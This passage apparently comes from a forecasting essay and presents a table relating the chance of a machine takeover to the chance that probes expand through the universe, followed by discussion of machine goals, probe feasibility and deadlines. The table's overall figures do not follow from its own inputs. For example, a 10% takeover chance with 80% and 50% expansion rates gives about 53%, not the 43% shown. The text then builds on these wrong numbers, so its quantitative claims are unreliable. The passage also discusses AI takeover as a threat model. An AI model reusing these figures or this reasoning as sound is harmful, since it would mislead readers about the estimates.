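| Chance of takeover (*T*) | Expansion after a takeover (*a*) | Expansion without a takeover (*b*) | Overall chance of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 43% |
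| 50% | 80% | 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 11% |

In the first two rows, making a takeover five times as likely raises the chance of expansion only from 43% to 54%, because people would often send out probes even without a takeover. If a takeover seems unlikely, the estimate depends mostly on whether humans, or machines acting for them, would choose to expand. The more likely a takeover seems, the more the estimate depends on whether the machines' goals have an upper limit and whether they would fear creating rivals.

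Every row depends equally on whether the probes are physically feasible, which is less certain for travel between galaxies than within the Milky Way. Lowering the chance that intergalactic probes can work from 90% to 30% would reduce the first row from 43% to 14%.

The choice of deadline may affect estimates more than any other factor. By 2070, even a successful expansion would hardly have left the solar system. An estimate of whether machines will ever spread through the universe depends heavily on whether many independent parties can launch probes or a single agent controls the Earth, and on how long that control lasts.
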